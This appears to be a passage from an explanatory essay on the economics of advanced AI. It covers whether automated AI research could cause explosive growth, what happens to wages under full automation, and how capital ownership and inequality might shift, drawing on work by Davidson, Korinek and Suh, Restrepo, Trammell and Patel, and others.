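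Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches that point in about forty years. Much of the difference is probably because Davidson and colleagues assume that AI already does all software research, while Jones and Tonetti have machines take over tasks gradually.

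The 5% figure shows that the result doesn't depend on robots taking over most physical work first. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. Economists who expect the last tasks to be automated slowly would reject that condition, so the simulation doesn't settle the dispute. The six-year figure estimates how fast growth might accelerate once software research no longer needs people, but not when that will happen.

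Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated AI research: 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The essay draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so it is not independent support for their model. Building chip factories takes longer than changing code, so the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are probably also the slowest.

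### A rough estimate of the present loop

Cunningham, Halperin, Trammell and others try to estimate whether current AI already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

They assume that the pace of progress grows in proportion to research effort in the long run, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. Based on the past relationship between computing power and scores, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

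The last part is how much each point raises research effort, and there is little evidence on this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to report roughly a tenfold gain.

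Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also note that research needs computing power as well as people, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity does. In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share is right and the inputs combine in Cobb-Douglas form, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

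Other uncertainties could make the loop look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold figure and keeping everything else the same lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough to sustain acceleration if it applied to all research effort, but not if it applied only to researchers' labour. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which published estimates one uses.

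A different method avoids the survey but depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, which no laboratory publishes. Older estimates suggest that a one-point gain on the index is worth about 16% to 35% more copies of the model. Even at the upper end, that share would have to be about half before each point added 15% to total research effort. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if this share is still low, it would not stay low for long at that pace.

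Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more to research as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result concerns AI that still works alongside people, while the simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that people are no longer needed for software research, so the two don't contradict each other.

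### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It rates research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none had reached AL5.

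Anthropic produced these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is large enough that moderate errors would not change its direction, though they could change its size considerably. Outsiders can't check either figure.

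The index does not measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, research isn't necessarily a quarter faster, because the remaining work may take up most of the time. A task might count as AL4 whether its supervisor spends five minutes or five hours on it. The index could therefore rise for a long time before AI progress sped up much, or progress could speed up greatly while the share at AL5 stayed at zero.

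Other measures of the effect vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI may write longer programs or ones that matter less. People are also not very good at estimating their own productivity. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

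One of Anthropic's comparisons bears more directly on whether AI can direct research. It tested whether Claude or a human researcher made the better decision about what to do next. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is part of what researchers call taste, which many people expected AI to lack. However, the test covers only individual decisions, and a research programme also depends on noticing when the whole approach is wrong.

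### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If thinking can't easily replace experiments, a huge increase in AI researchers would mostly leave more of them waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace one with the other, but their results were inconclusive.

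*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the prospect of an explosion seriously but says that limits on computing power or data may slow software progress. Automation can partly relieve a shortage of computing power by making better use of existing chips, and the economic loop can eventually pay for more chips. Neither helps much if researchers have to wait for a power station. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

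A less obvious problem is that better algorithms may only be useful with more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000 as well, capability reaches a million. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithms might therefore have improved much less over that period if the supply of chips had stayed fixed, as the simplest models of a software explosion assume.

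Even unlimited chips would not let researchers do everything at once. In Trammell's example, engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because some tests must wait for the results of others. He adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard conclusion holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

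Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. In his example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with Einstein and Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Researchers could measure this limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when additional agents begin to repeat each other's work.

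AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI is becoming central to building AI, but that each additional agent will contribute less and progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much parallel work can speed up a task. If agents can share 90% of a project but the other 10% must be done in sequence, even unlimited agents can finish it only ten times faster. Lambert can imagine one researcher directing three or four agents well, and perhaps thirty or forty, but he thinks very few people could come up with 300 useful tasks a day.

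That last limit applies to human managers, and Lambert only predicts that AI managers will soon meet it too. Amdahl's law also treats the sequential share as fixed, whereas in Trammell's model better tools can reduce it. Lambert's stronger point is that current agents do best when they have one number to improve. Good researchers have to make many ideas work together, and a model that scores better on a single test is often no more useful to its users.

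### Faster algorithms and a larger economy

Lambert's distinction also matters for economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The software loop requires only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve at an accelerating rate in programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at running a business or caring for patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than accelerating progress across all tasks.

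Even a narrow acceleration could be temporary. If AI can improve only some of the processes needed to train a model, the others become bottlenecks. Some parts of AI development are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which could look like the start of an explosion while they last.

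A narrow acceleration would also do less to strengthen the economic loop, because AI that is good mainly at improving AI would bring in little revenue from the rest of the economy. The acceleration might then stall for lack of chips. For now, though, AI companies pay for research largely with investors' money rather than revenue, so the loop can grow faster than actual economic gains as long as investors expect those gains to come.

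## What happens to wages

Output can grow a lot without wages rising. In the earlier example where machines and workers were perfect substitutes, ten times as much capital quadrupled output but left the wage unchanged. So economists can agree that AI would make the world much richer and still disagree about whether an ordinary person could live on a wage.

### Why automation has raised wages so far

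In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) writes that the people he meets in the AI industry are certain their technology will put many people out of work. They reason that machines leave workers with fewer and fewer tasks, and that the resulting glut of labour pushes wages down. Smith points out that the median American actually earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

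The economist Alex Imas, who works on AGI at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right about which jobs machines would take. But Ricardo did not foresee, Imas said, that cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on other things, mostly services, and that this spending would create new work. According to Imas, the share of prime-age Americans in work is now the highest since 2000.

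Workers in a trade that automates may or may not share in the gains. Suppose AI takes over nine of the ten equal tasks in a job. A worker who concentrates on the tenth can serve ten times as many customers, so the trade employs more people only if customers buy more than ten times as much. Farming shed workers as it became more productive because people eventually have enough food. As software gets cheaper, demand for it may grow much more than demand for food did.

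New kinds of work also helped. Smith notes that nobody in 1950 was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist. But *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old steps. Writing prompts for AI, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

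Finally, labour stayed scarce. Trammell argued in the interview with Patel that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. Across the whole supply chain for computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the value and labour earns the rest. More machines therefore still meant more demand for people somewhere in the chain. Labour would no longer be scarce after the arrival of AGI, though goods would still get cheaper.

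Even in the past, the gains did not always reach the people whose jobs disappeared. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic exchanges. Imas says the operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay.

### Comparative advantage and the price of an AI-hour

The most common argument that people will keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything comes from the theory of trade. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of code or 20 reports in an hour, while a person can produce one unit of code or one report. Each report the AI writes means five fewer units of code, while each report the person writes means only one fewer. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in reports, despite being 20 times slower at writing them.

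If the number of AI-hours is fixed and all of them are in use, a firm gains by hiring the person to write reports. Each report the person writes frees three minutes of AI time, which is enough to produce five more units of code. Both the firm and the person gain from any hourly wage worth between one and five units of code.

Now suppose anyone can rent another AI-hour for $2. The firm no longer has to give up any code to get a report, because it can rent three more minutes of AI time for $0.10. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the hour it takes them to write the same report. The person still has a comparative advantage in reports, since an hour of coding would earn them only $0.02.

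In this example, a human hour can earn at most one twentieth of the price of an AI-hour, which is $20 if an AI-hour sells for $400 and $50 if it sells for $1,000. People can use comparative advantage to decide which work to do, but the price of AI determines whether they can live on the pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection, that the theory implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Korinek makes the point using trade between countries, where both sides benefit from trading but one side's exports can lose most of their value over time.

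At these prices, a wage of $0.10 buys one report or five units of code, and a person working without AI could produce only one of either in an hour. The wage would therefore not necessarily buy less of everything, but it could no longer buy anything that AI had not made cheaper, such as a place to live.

### Whether AI stays scarce

Smith thinks an hour of AI work could stay expensive because it requires computing power, which human work does not. In his example, a gigaflop of computing power (a billion calculations a second) produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor instead of an engineer would give up $1,000 an hour, so the human does the medical work. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also relies on AI being limited by computing power, while people are limited by time.

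The example works as long as the clinic can't get another gigaflop. If it could add one for $50, it would have an AI doctor and an AI engineer, and the human doctor would have to compete with a $50 appointment that is five times as good. When a reader raised a version of this objection, Smith replied that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant AI became. He argued that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore the cost of using it for minor tasks. But firms put AI to its most valuable uses first, so additional AI-hours go to less valuable ones. The price rises only if valuable new uses appear faster than new computing power.

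Byrnes's race between supply and demand applies here too. He says Maxwell Tabarrok considers only demand when he argues that AGI will not make labour worthless because an economy keeps finding more for capable workers to do. Byrnes thinks supply will outpace demand. He guesses, based on how much computation a brain does, that the chips and electricity for a human-level AI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices.

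For now, demand for computing power seems to be growing faster than supply. Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although the world has far more computing power and better chips. Smith also cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Both facts support Smith's argument for the next few years, but they aren't good evidence about an economy in which AI can design and build the factories, because high chip prices are a reason to build more chips. Korinek, writing when a leading Nvidia chip cost about $60,000, was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years.

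When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had said only that well-paid work was possible, if something limits AI but not people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. This makes his position easier to defend, but it is now a policy proposal rather than a forecast. Workers' wages would depend on a legal limit on the AI they compete with, and everyone would give up the output that more data centres could have produced.

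### Workers who can be copied

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that economists who appeal to comparative advantage assume without noticing that a worker can't be in two places at once. A surgeon who types letters has less time to operate, but if an AI can start another copy of itself to do the extra work, it gives up only the cost of running that copy. Kulveit says comparative advantage would then be compatible with wages at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

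He adds that the effective wage could be zero, because working with people also has costs. An employer today would not hire a five-year-old at any wage, even though the child presumably has a comparative advantage in something. Byrnes similarly compares people among advanced AIs to a moody seven-year-old, whom a high-tech factory would pay to keep out. Others pointed to child actors and models, who are hired because they are children, but such jobs are rare.

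A little friction in working with people would be enough to remove the gain from hiring them. In the example above, the AI writes a report in three minutes. If it spends three minutes explaining the work to a person and checking the result, hiring the person saves nothing, even at a wage of zero. This holds at any price for an AI-hour, so it is also a problem for Smith's argument, which requires both that AI is scarce and that people are easy for AI to work with.

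Quality could have the same effect. Trammell draws on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a firm may keep a worker on tasks that a machine could do, because the machine's poorer work would spoil the rest of the product. He points out in the Patel interview that the same logic would apply in reverse once machines did better work than people, and a firm might then not let people do even a tenth of the job.

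### Wages tied to computing power

Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if holding its quantity fixed would eventually either stop growth or make the work's price rise without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it while its price stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

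In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If people did one bottleneck task by themselves, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. In trade theory, a large enough country makes both goods and so sets their relative price, while the small country specialises and trades at that price. In the earlier example, the AI sector is the large country, so a report always trades for five units of code. The person gets the entire gain from trade but still earns $0.10 if an AI-hour costs $2.

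A worker's wage in bottleneck work equals the value of the computing power needed to replace them. In supplementary work, the wage is lower than that, since otherwise firms would automate the work. People may therefore keep jobs that machines could do, but only because their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Restrepo expects these wages to level off above zero, while Smith expects them to keep rising. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, doubling computing power eventually doubles output, so each additional unit of computing power adds the same amount of output. Wages then level off too, because they depend on the value of the computing power a worker saves. Better algorithms would not necessarily lower wages. If AI needed half as much computing power for every kind of work, a worker would save half as much, but each unit saved would produce twice as much, so wages would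 stay the same. Wages would fall if AI improved faster at the work people do than at everything else.

Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because total computing power keeps growing while the human contribution is fixed. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that the world's computers could do about 10^21 in 2023, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit might be 10^54. Labour would keep a large share of income for a long time if replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain provides, but the share would fall much sooner if it took far less, as it already does for arithmetic.

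How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when the computing power it needs becomes cheap enough, so wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Wages can then rise or fall suddenly, and workers whose last task is automated immediately lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

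Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This argument holds only if people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone that also needed land or energy would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The pre-AGI economy in Restrepo's proof also has no computing power or other machines. Today's wages depend on two centuries of accumulated equipment, so the result doesn't rule out a fall from their current level.

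### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh include that equipment in their model, which divides work into very small tasks of different complexity. Machines take over the simpler tasks first. Each task is essential, and a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. As automation spreads, output rises, which tends to raise wages, but workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which tends to lower them. The rise in output has the stronger effect at the start, but crowding outweighs it near the end.

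Wages reach their floor before machines can do everything. Suppose there are ten units of capital for each worker. Once machines can do more than 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%, the remaining tasks no longer need the whole workforce. Some people then have to do work that machines also do, and every worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. This threshold is the same however easily one task can substitute for another. In Korinek and Suh's example with this much capital and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%. So if the tasks that only people can do are too few to employ everyone, they may hold back growth, as in Jones's model of weak links, without protecting wages.

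More capital raises the threshold, because workers become scarce only once machines are plentiful. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
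| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while the wage stays constant. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, which is what a worker in the model would produce without machines. This fall is compatible with Restrepo's claim that AGI raises wages, because Restrepo compares the outcome with people working unaided. The effect on a household's income depends on how much capital it owns. With the starting stock of capital, someone who owned an equal share of it would see their total income rise from 2.14 to 2.80, while someone who owned none would lose almost two thirds of their income.

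Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, the same parameters imply that wages eventually grow at twice that rate, up to 18% a year when the rate is 9%. Beyond that, investment can't keep up. Wages grow by 12% a year when the rate is 12% and by 6% when it is 15%, and above 18% they fall to the floor and stay there. These numbers depend on an unusually productive capital stock, and the pace of automation is an assumption of the model. It is more believable that a best pace exists than that it has any particular value. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could greatly benefit workers but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

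Fixed inputs such as minerals or land make the outlook for wages worse, because diminishing returns eventually stop investment from keeping ahead of automation. If these inputs receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25, even in the business-as-usual case. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the returns to workers as well as machines.

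Smith cites the paper as a formal treatment of his idea, and accepts that wages might partly collapse, though never to zero. He calls the difference between the good and bad outcomes an edge case, which depends on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do. Given the threshold, a few such tasks may not be enough for the good outcome.

### Why people are not horses, and how much that helps

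In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines would displace workers as tractors had displaced horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of pulling, but their owners stopped feeding them. Smith takes the comparison seriously. He notes that horses became unaffordable because of the cost of urban land for stables and human time to look after them, even as feed got cheaper. The equivalent threat to people is that AI companies might bid up energy prices until ordinary households can't afford fuel or food. As precedents, he cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water while nearby households sometimes run short, and late nineteenth-century India, where growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

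The comparison with horses fails in part because people can own assets and vote. People who held shares in tractor companies gained from the machines that replaced horses. Smith expects most governments to tax AI's owners or limit AI's energy use rather than let citizens starve. Imas cites work by Andy Hall suggesting that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment is enough to transform politics, and points to how quickly governments paid out money during the pandemic. Imas worries more about people gradually moving into worse-paid work without any single moment that looks like an emergency.

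Dividends and government payments would give people income without restoring their wages, and would last only as long as people kept their property rights and political power. Wages themselves could survive because people want things from each other that they never wanted from horses. Imas says a horse was only a means of producing something, so customers lost nothing when an engine replaced it.

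### Work that people want a person to do

Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. He thinks ballet dancers are a misleading example, because the sector could include many ordinary jobs. Even if AI did all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, the doctor would still have a job if patients would pay more to hear the result from a person.

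Imas and his colleagues tested this preference for human work with an art print, for which people bid real money. When only one copy existed, people paid far more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI version stayed about the same. Imas concludes that buyers of the single print were paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment supports the idea that people prefer human work, but it also suggests that mass production removes much of the premium they will pay for it. That would matter less for a conversation with a doctor, since each conversation is unique.

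Korinek lists eight reasons demand for human work might survive AGI. He expects four of them to fade: the time it takes to build and adopt machines, knowledge that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and laws that reserve certain jobs for people. The other four may last longer: authentic connection, interest in human performers and athletes, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI is doing what people want. Even these might weaken, because a parent who prefers a human carer, for example, would have to give up more and more quality as the machines improved.

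Restrepo goes further and treats the human touch as something that enough computing power can make up for. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when they could have a team of superhuman ones available at any hour. If he is right, the cost of that team limits what a human therapist can earn. That limit wouldn't apply to services where some customers would refuse AI at any quality, as Imas's argument allows. The art print experiment can't distinguish between these views, because it compared a human product with an AI product of similar quality.

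Strong demand for human work could still leave labour with a tiny share of income. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who expects people to get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt, and to spend the rest of their growing wealth on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects new goods to keep the share spent on human work small with AI too, though he grants that it could go either way. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can multiply and vary them, most spending could shift to human services.

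Workers might be able to live on a small share of output. If output rises a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, total wages still rise by two thirds. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough work for people, such as the jobs of judges and priests.

However, someone has to pay those wages. Patel points out that people who sell services to each other would also want to buy machine-made goods, but the machines would not buy human services in return, so money would flow steadily out of the human economy. Byrnes thinks that human services can support people only if some of them have another growing source of income, such as capital. He thinks it then hardly matters whether the others have jobs, because they could live on transfers. That conclusion depends on the transfers being made. If the owners of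 capital preferred hiring people to giving money away, the others would still need jobs to get an income.

The richest people may not spend that way. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses it to build data centres. Trammell adds that people who always want more capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their tastes will matter more than the average person's. Imas replies that if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on investment would fall and the rich would then consume more.

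### What employment data can show

By 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment. Imas told Patel that any effect was hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis, even in software engineering. Hiring of junior developers was still growing but somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior developers had, if anything, increased.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen see a clearer effect on the young. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, updates their earlier "Canaries" study and reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The same gap would appear if their employment stayed flat while that of their peers grew by 23%, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

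AI could produce such a gap by doing the simpler work that firms used to give to beginners. But a hiring freeze for any other reason would also hurt beginners first, because it spares people who already have jobs. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could therefore produce much the same gap, if they affected technology firms more than others. Company announcements don't help much in telling these causes apart. Imas suspects that some firms blame AI for ordinary layoffs, or even lay people off, to avoid seeming outdated. He considers graduates' complaints about the job market anecdotal, since some graduates have always struggled to find work.

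Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be weak evidence about wages under AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through most of the process of automation, so one would expect healthy employment today whether or not wages eventually collapse. A fall in junior hiring could be the start of general displacement, or it could be a shift like the one that displaced telephone operators, which is painful for one group while other work expands.

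It would be more useful to measure the quantities on which the models disagree. Imas says that economists lack data on how strongly demand responds to lower prices, and on how much more people would pay to keep a person in each part of a service. Surveys and experiments could measure both now. The rental price of computing power would show whether supply was overtaking demand, as Byrnes expects. Trammell's measure, capital's share of a product's value across its whole supply chain, would show more directly whether the old pattern had ended. If that share rose from about half, as in electronics, to nearly all, making more of the product would create almost no work for people.

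## Who owns the machines

If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, a household's spending power would depend mostly on what it owned or what a government gave it.

### Piketty's claim and the standard reply

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a major war destroys it. The rich save more of their income than others and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Piketty attributed this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments.

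Most economists reply that accumulation used to correct itself. A family that saves more adds to the total stock of capital, which lowers the return on everyone's capital and raises wages. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cut its owners' income to about a fifth of what it had been. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, compares capital to oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the gains go to their customers, even if the same few people still own every well.

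Piketty's argument requires capital and labour to have been gross substitutes for centuries. As evidence, he cites Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and where capital's share of income was also lower then. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have had a larger share. Trammell and Patel think the pattern could have other causes, since both governments regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices.

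The direction of invention also counts against Piketty. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more productive would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more productive. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour instead, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel accept this reply for the past but expect it to fail after full automation, which they define as a state where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, possibly for very high wages, but production would not need them. Returns on capital would then stay high as machines multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

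The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount per person. The US Gini coefficient is 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution, which means that two random Americans' incomes differ, on average, by 84% of the average income. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund (a fund that owns a slice of every company) and the capital share rose to 100%, income would be as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75.

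Poorer people own less of the capital that would gain from automation. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home, and ordinary houses don't help build robots or run data centres. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. From these and similar figures, Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient of over 0.9 for shares, roughly what it would be if a tenth of the population owned all the shares equally and everyone else owned none. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

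If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would stop rising at that point. It would keep rising if some people persistently saved more or earned more. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and live entirely on their capital. One reinvests 90% of its returns and the other reinvests 80%. At a return of 5%, their fortunes grow by 4.5% and 4% a year, and after a century they are worth $82 million and $51 million. At a return of 30%, their fortunes grow by 27% and 24% a year, and after a century the thriftier family is eleven times as rich as the other.

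The same difference in thrift therefore matters much more in a fast-growing economy. When labour is scarce, accumulation also pushes returns down, and a family that falls behind can save out of its wages. Neither would happen after full automation, so any lasting difference in how fast families' wealth grows would eventually give one family nearly all of it.

Trammell and Patel also expect rich people to earn higher returns, because the most promising companies increasingly stay private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, probably because more of a firm's value now lies in its technology, which small investors can't easily judge and the firm would rather not reveal. New founders still displace some old fortunes, but that would end if AI systems founded the companies and existing owners collected the profits.

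Trammell was less worried about private companies in the later interview with Patel. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon, and that AI could make the required disclosures much cheaper. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier for ordinary people. If so, the spiral would depend mainly on differences in saving.

Those differences would have to last for generations. Great fortunes have usually shrunk because heirs spent them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel think owners will get better at preventing this, through family trusts that limit what heirs can spend and AI managers that reliably follow a fixed rule. Heirs would also have a stronger reason to be careful, because they could never earn back a lost fortune by working.

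### Poor countries and catch-up growth

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers with little equipment, and imported machines and methods quickly made those workers more productive. Trammell and Patel, following a 2021 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that poor countries could no longer catch up this way once machines can replace workers, because capital would no longer be especially useful where labour is cheap. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would continue to have roughly a tenth of the US income per person if both countries saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

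Foreign investment would help host countries much less than it used to. A foreign textile factory pays wages to local workers, but a fully automated one would pay almost everything to its owners abroad. It would raise the host country's GDP but do little for its people's incomes, unless their government could tax it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that such outflows can even lower measured inequality within a country, because the largest incomes leave it.

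A few countries could live on income from oil or minerals, but these resources generate only a small share of the world's income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

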